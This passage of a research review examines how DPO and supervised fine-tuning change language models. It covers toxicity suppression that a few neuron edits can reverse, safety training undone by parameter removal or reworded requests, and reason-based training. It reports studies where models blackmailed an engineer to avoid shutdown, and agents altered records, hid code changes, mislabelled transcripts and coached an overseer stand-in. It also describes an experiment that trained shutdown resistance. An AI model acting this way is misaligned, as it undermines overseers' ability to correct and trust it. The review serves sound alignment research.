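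They then applied DPO to GPT-2. The prompts were sentences from Wikipedia, the chosen answers were GPT-2's own most likely continuations, and the rejected answers were continuations they had steered towards toxicity. The chosen answers therefore contained little that the model didn't already do, so it could learn almost nothing from the pairs except what to avoid. On 1,199 web prompts selected to elicit toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

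This experiment is good evidence that suppression carries over to new prompts. The test prompts came from a different source than the training prompts, and the model behaved better on them even though training had given it almost nothing new to imitate. But training and testing both targeted toxicity, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning to avoid toxicity would also reduce other faults, such as deception.

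DPO left the model's capacity for toxic language in place. The toxic value vectors barely changed during training, and every set of parameters that Lee and colleagues compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Many small changes in earlier layers added up to an *offset*, a consistent shift in the hidden embedding that kept it away from the regions where toxic neurons activate. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, with almost no change in how well the model predicted ordinary text.

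Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that the toxic neurons explain only a small part of the improvement. They took the original model and set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to the activations they have after DPO, leaving everything else unchanged. They repeated this for four models:

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Part of the fall due to toxic neurons |
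|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half the neurons moved away from the toxic direction, and the others moved towards it. Among those that moved away, activations fell in neurons aligned with toxicity and rose in neurons pointing in the opposite direction. Copying these shifts into the original models reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, and considerably more in GPT-2 and Mistral.

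Yang and colleagues call the neurons whose activations rose "anti-toxic". Some of these neurons have value vectors that are roughly the reverse of vectors that promote swear words, so activating them more pushes harder against swearing. We can't tell from the network's activity whether it learned to be polite or learned not to be rude, because moving towards one end of a single direction is the same as moving away from the other.

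Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity without training. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in the direction that opposes toxicity. This worked at least as well as DPO in all four models, although the models' text matched reference passages slightly less well. They infer that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities and that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring them back. The GPT-2 experiment with seven neurons supports this for one model, but Yang and colleagues did not test how easily such disruptions undo DPO in their four models.

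Positive-only training can also leave an old ability intact, so the negative updates may not be the reason it survives. Lee and colleagues cite experiments by Jain and colleagues in which ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic tasks added only a "wrapper" in the late layers. Both toxicity studies compare DPO with direct changes to the model's activations, not with SFT on the non-toxic continuations, so they don't isolate the effect of the negative updates. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the reference model causes the small, scattered changes. If so, other methods with this penalty should cause similar changes, whatever their balance of positive and negative updates.

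Refusal training has a similar weakness, although a model that learns to refuse by imitation is being taught what to do rather than what to avoid. According to Yang and colleagues' review of earlier work, safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and removing a carefully chosen 3% of a model's parameters can undo it. Lee and colleagues describe attacks that search for wordings of a request that bring back suppressed behaviour. A model may learn how to begin a refusal in familiar contexts without learning to recognise the same request in another form. Training on more varied requests might correct this, whether it makes refusals more likely, harmful answers less likely, or both.

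### An offset on every prompt

*MetaSteer* (2026), which proposes a method for steering models, approximates DPO as adding the same vector to the hidden embedding on every prompt. If this approximation holds, DPO should change the log-probability gap between two given tokens by the same amount on every prompt, including prompts unlike those in training, because logits are inner products with the hidden embedding.

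Suppose the vector adds 2 to the log-odds of refusing. The model's refusal rate then rises from 50% to 88% for one request, and from 5% to 28% for another that is harmless. On this account the model does have guidance on new prompts, but the guidance is the same whatever the prompt is about. The approximation holds only for small changes, and a real network can also learn to apply a shift in some contexts but not others.

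The content of the shift depends on how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) used a preference loss to train adapters that steer interpretable features inside models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Switching off groups of features showed that style features contributed most to reducing the loss. A model that has learned mainly a style from its preference pairs will presumably use that style on unfamiliar prompts too, where it may help little.

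*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) directly compares DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains only on positive examples. In the simplified network it analyses, whose outputs change linearly with its parameters, a few difficult pairs determine the direction of the update, and much of what the chosen and rejected answers share cancels out. Training therefore makes large changes to relatively few parameters. In experiments on GPT-2, DPO on one task disturbed other tasks up to 35 times less than SFT did.

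Less interference protects abilities that the training wasn't meant to change. The same selectivity could also limit how far useful learning carries over to other tasks, although Sasaki and Sato's figure measures disturbance, not missed benefits. Wang and colleagues suggest the opposite for related tasks. They found that the negative half of DPO supported the final answers to out-of-distribution prompts late in training, so it may help DPO generalise better than SFT, as some earlier studies had reported. Both could be true if negative updates mainly change the features that separate good answers from bad, and those features matter in the new task.

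### Examples of good conduct and the reasons for it

Recent work on safety training is a useful control because it has varied the content of positive examples. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's later attempts to train this behaviour away.

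Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* is a second-hand summary, so its figures are less reliable than Anthropic's own would be. It reports that training on good responses lowered the blackmail rate in one test from 22% to 15%, and that adding ethical deliberation to the same responses lowered it to 3%. It also reports that 3 million tokens of data in which the model advises users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of data that imitated the test scenarios.

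If these figures are right, training a model on examples of what to do can also generalise poorly. The responses without deliberation were examples of good conduct, but most of the bad behaviour remained after training on them. The improvement came from changing the content of the examples, not from removing negative updates. The result from the advice dataset is more surprising, because the user had to make the difficult decision in that dataset, while the model had to make it in the tests.

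*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested the same idea on small Qwen models (4 billion parameters). One experiment taught a model to put its final answer in a box on mathematics problems and checked whether it did so on other prompts. Another taught concern for animal welfare, and a third taught resistance to being shut down. Each experiment compared SFT on examples of the behaviour alone with SFT that also gave the reason for it. Training with the reason generalised better. Since both versions used only positive updates, the difference must come from the content of the training text.

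In the third experiment, reasons also helped a model extend resistance to shutdown to new situations. A developer who teaches a bad principle by this method may therefore get more bad behaviour than one who teaches a few bad examples.

Reasons can also determine what a model learns from an example. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models on documents describing one of two sets of values, then fine-tuned all of them on the same examples of preferences about cheese. On new items, and on political opinions in areas such as literature, transport and art, each model followed the values described in its own documents. The same examples led to different behaviour because a preference for one cheese over another is compatible with many reasons. The examples also contributed to the result, since models trained only on the documents generalised less well.

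A preference label shows which answer was rejected but not why. The answer may have been rude, wrong or too long, for example. A model can learn the reason from what the rejected answers have in common if the pairs are varied, but a model trained on narrow pairs may learn the wrong reason. Adding more positive examples of the same narrow kind would not correct this.

Improvement on one kind of dilemma need not extend to others. After models had improved on the original blackmail scenarios, a follow-up published by Anthropic tested for problems in a wide range of other simulated jobs. Agents variously altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person standing in for a human overseer. The follow-up did not compare training methods, so these cases do not establish what caused the behaviour.

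*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (November 2026) takes another approach, training models to reason about and apply principles written in the prompt, including principles that never appeared in training. In 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons, the trained models followed unseen principles better than models that were only told to reflect on them. They also committed fewer serious violations, and both advantages extended to subjects outside the training data.

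The principles can include guardrails, so these models also learn some avoidance. Cheng's argument for prohibitions is more convincing for written rules than for negative updates. A written rule against helping with fraud covers a forged receipt even if no training example mentions receipts, as long as the model can recognize that the rule applies. If training instead lowers the probability of a few fraudulent answers, the model has to infer the rule from those answers.
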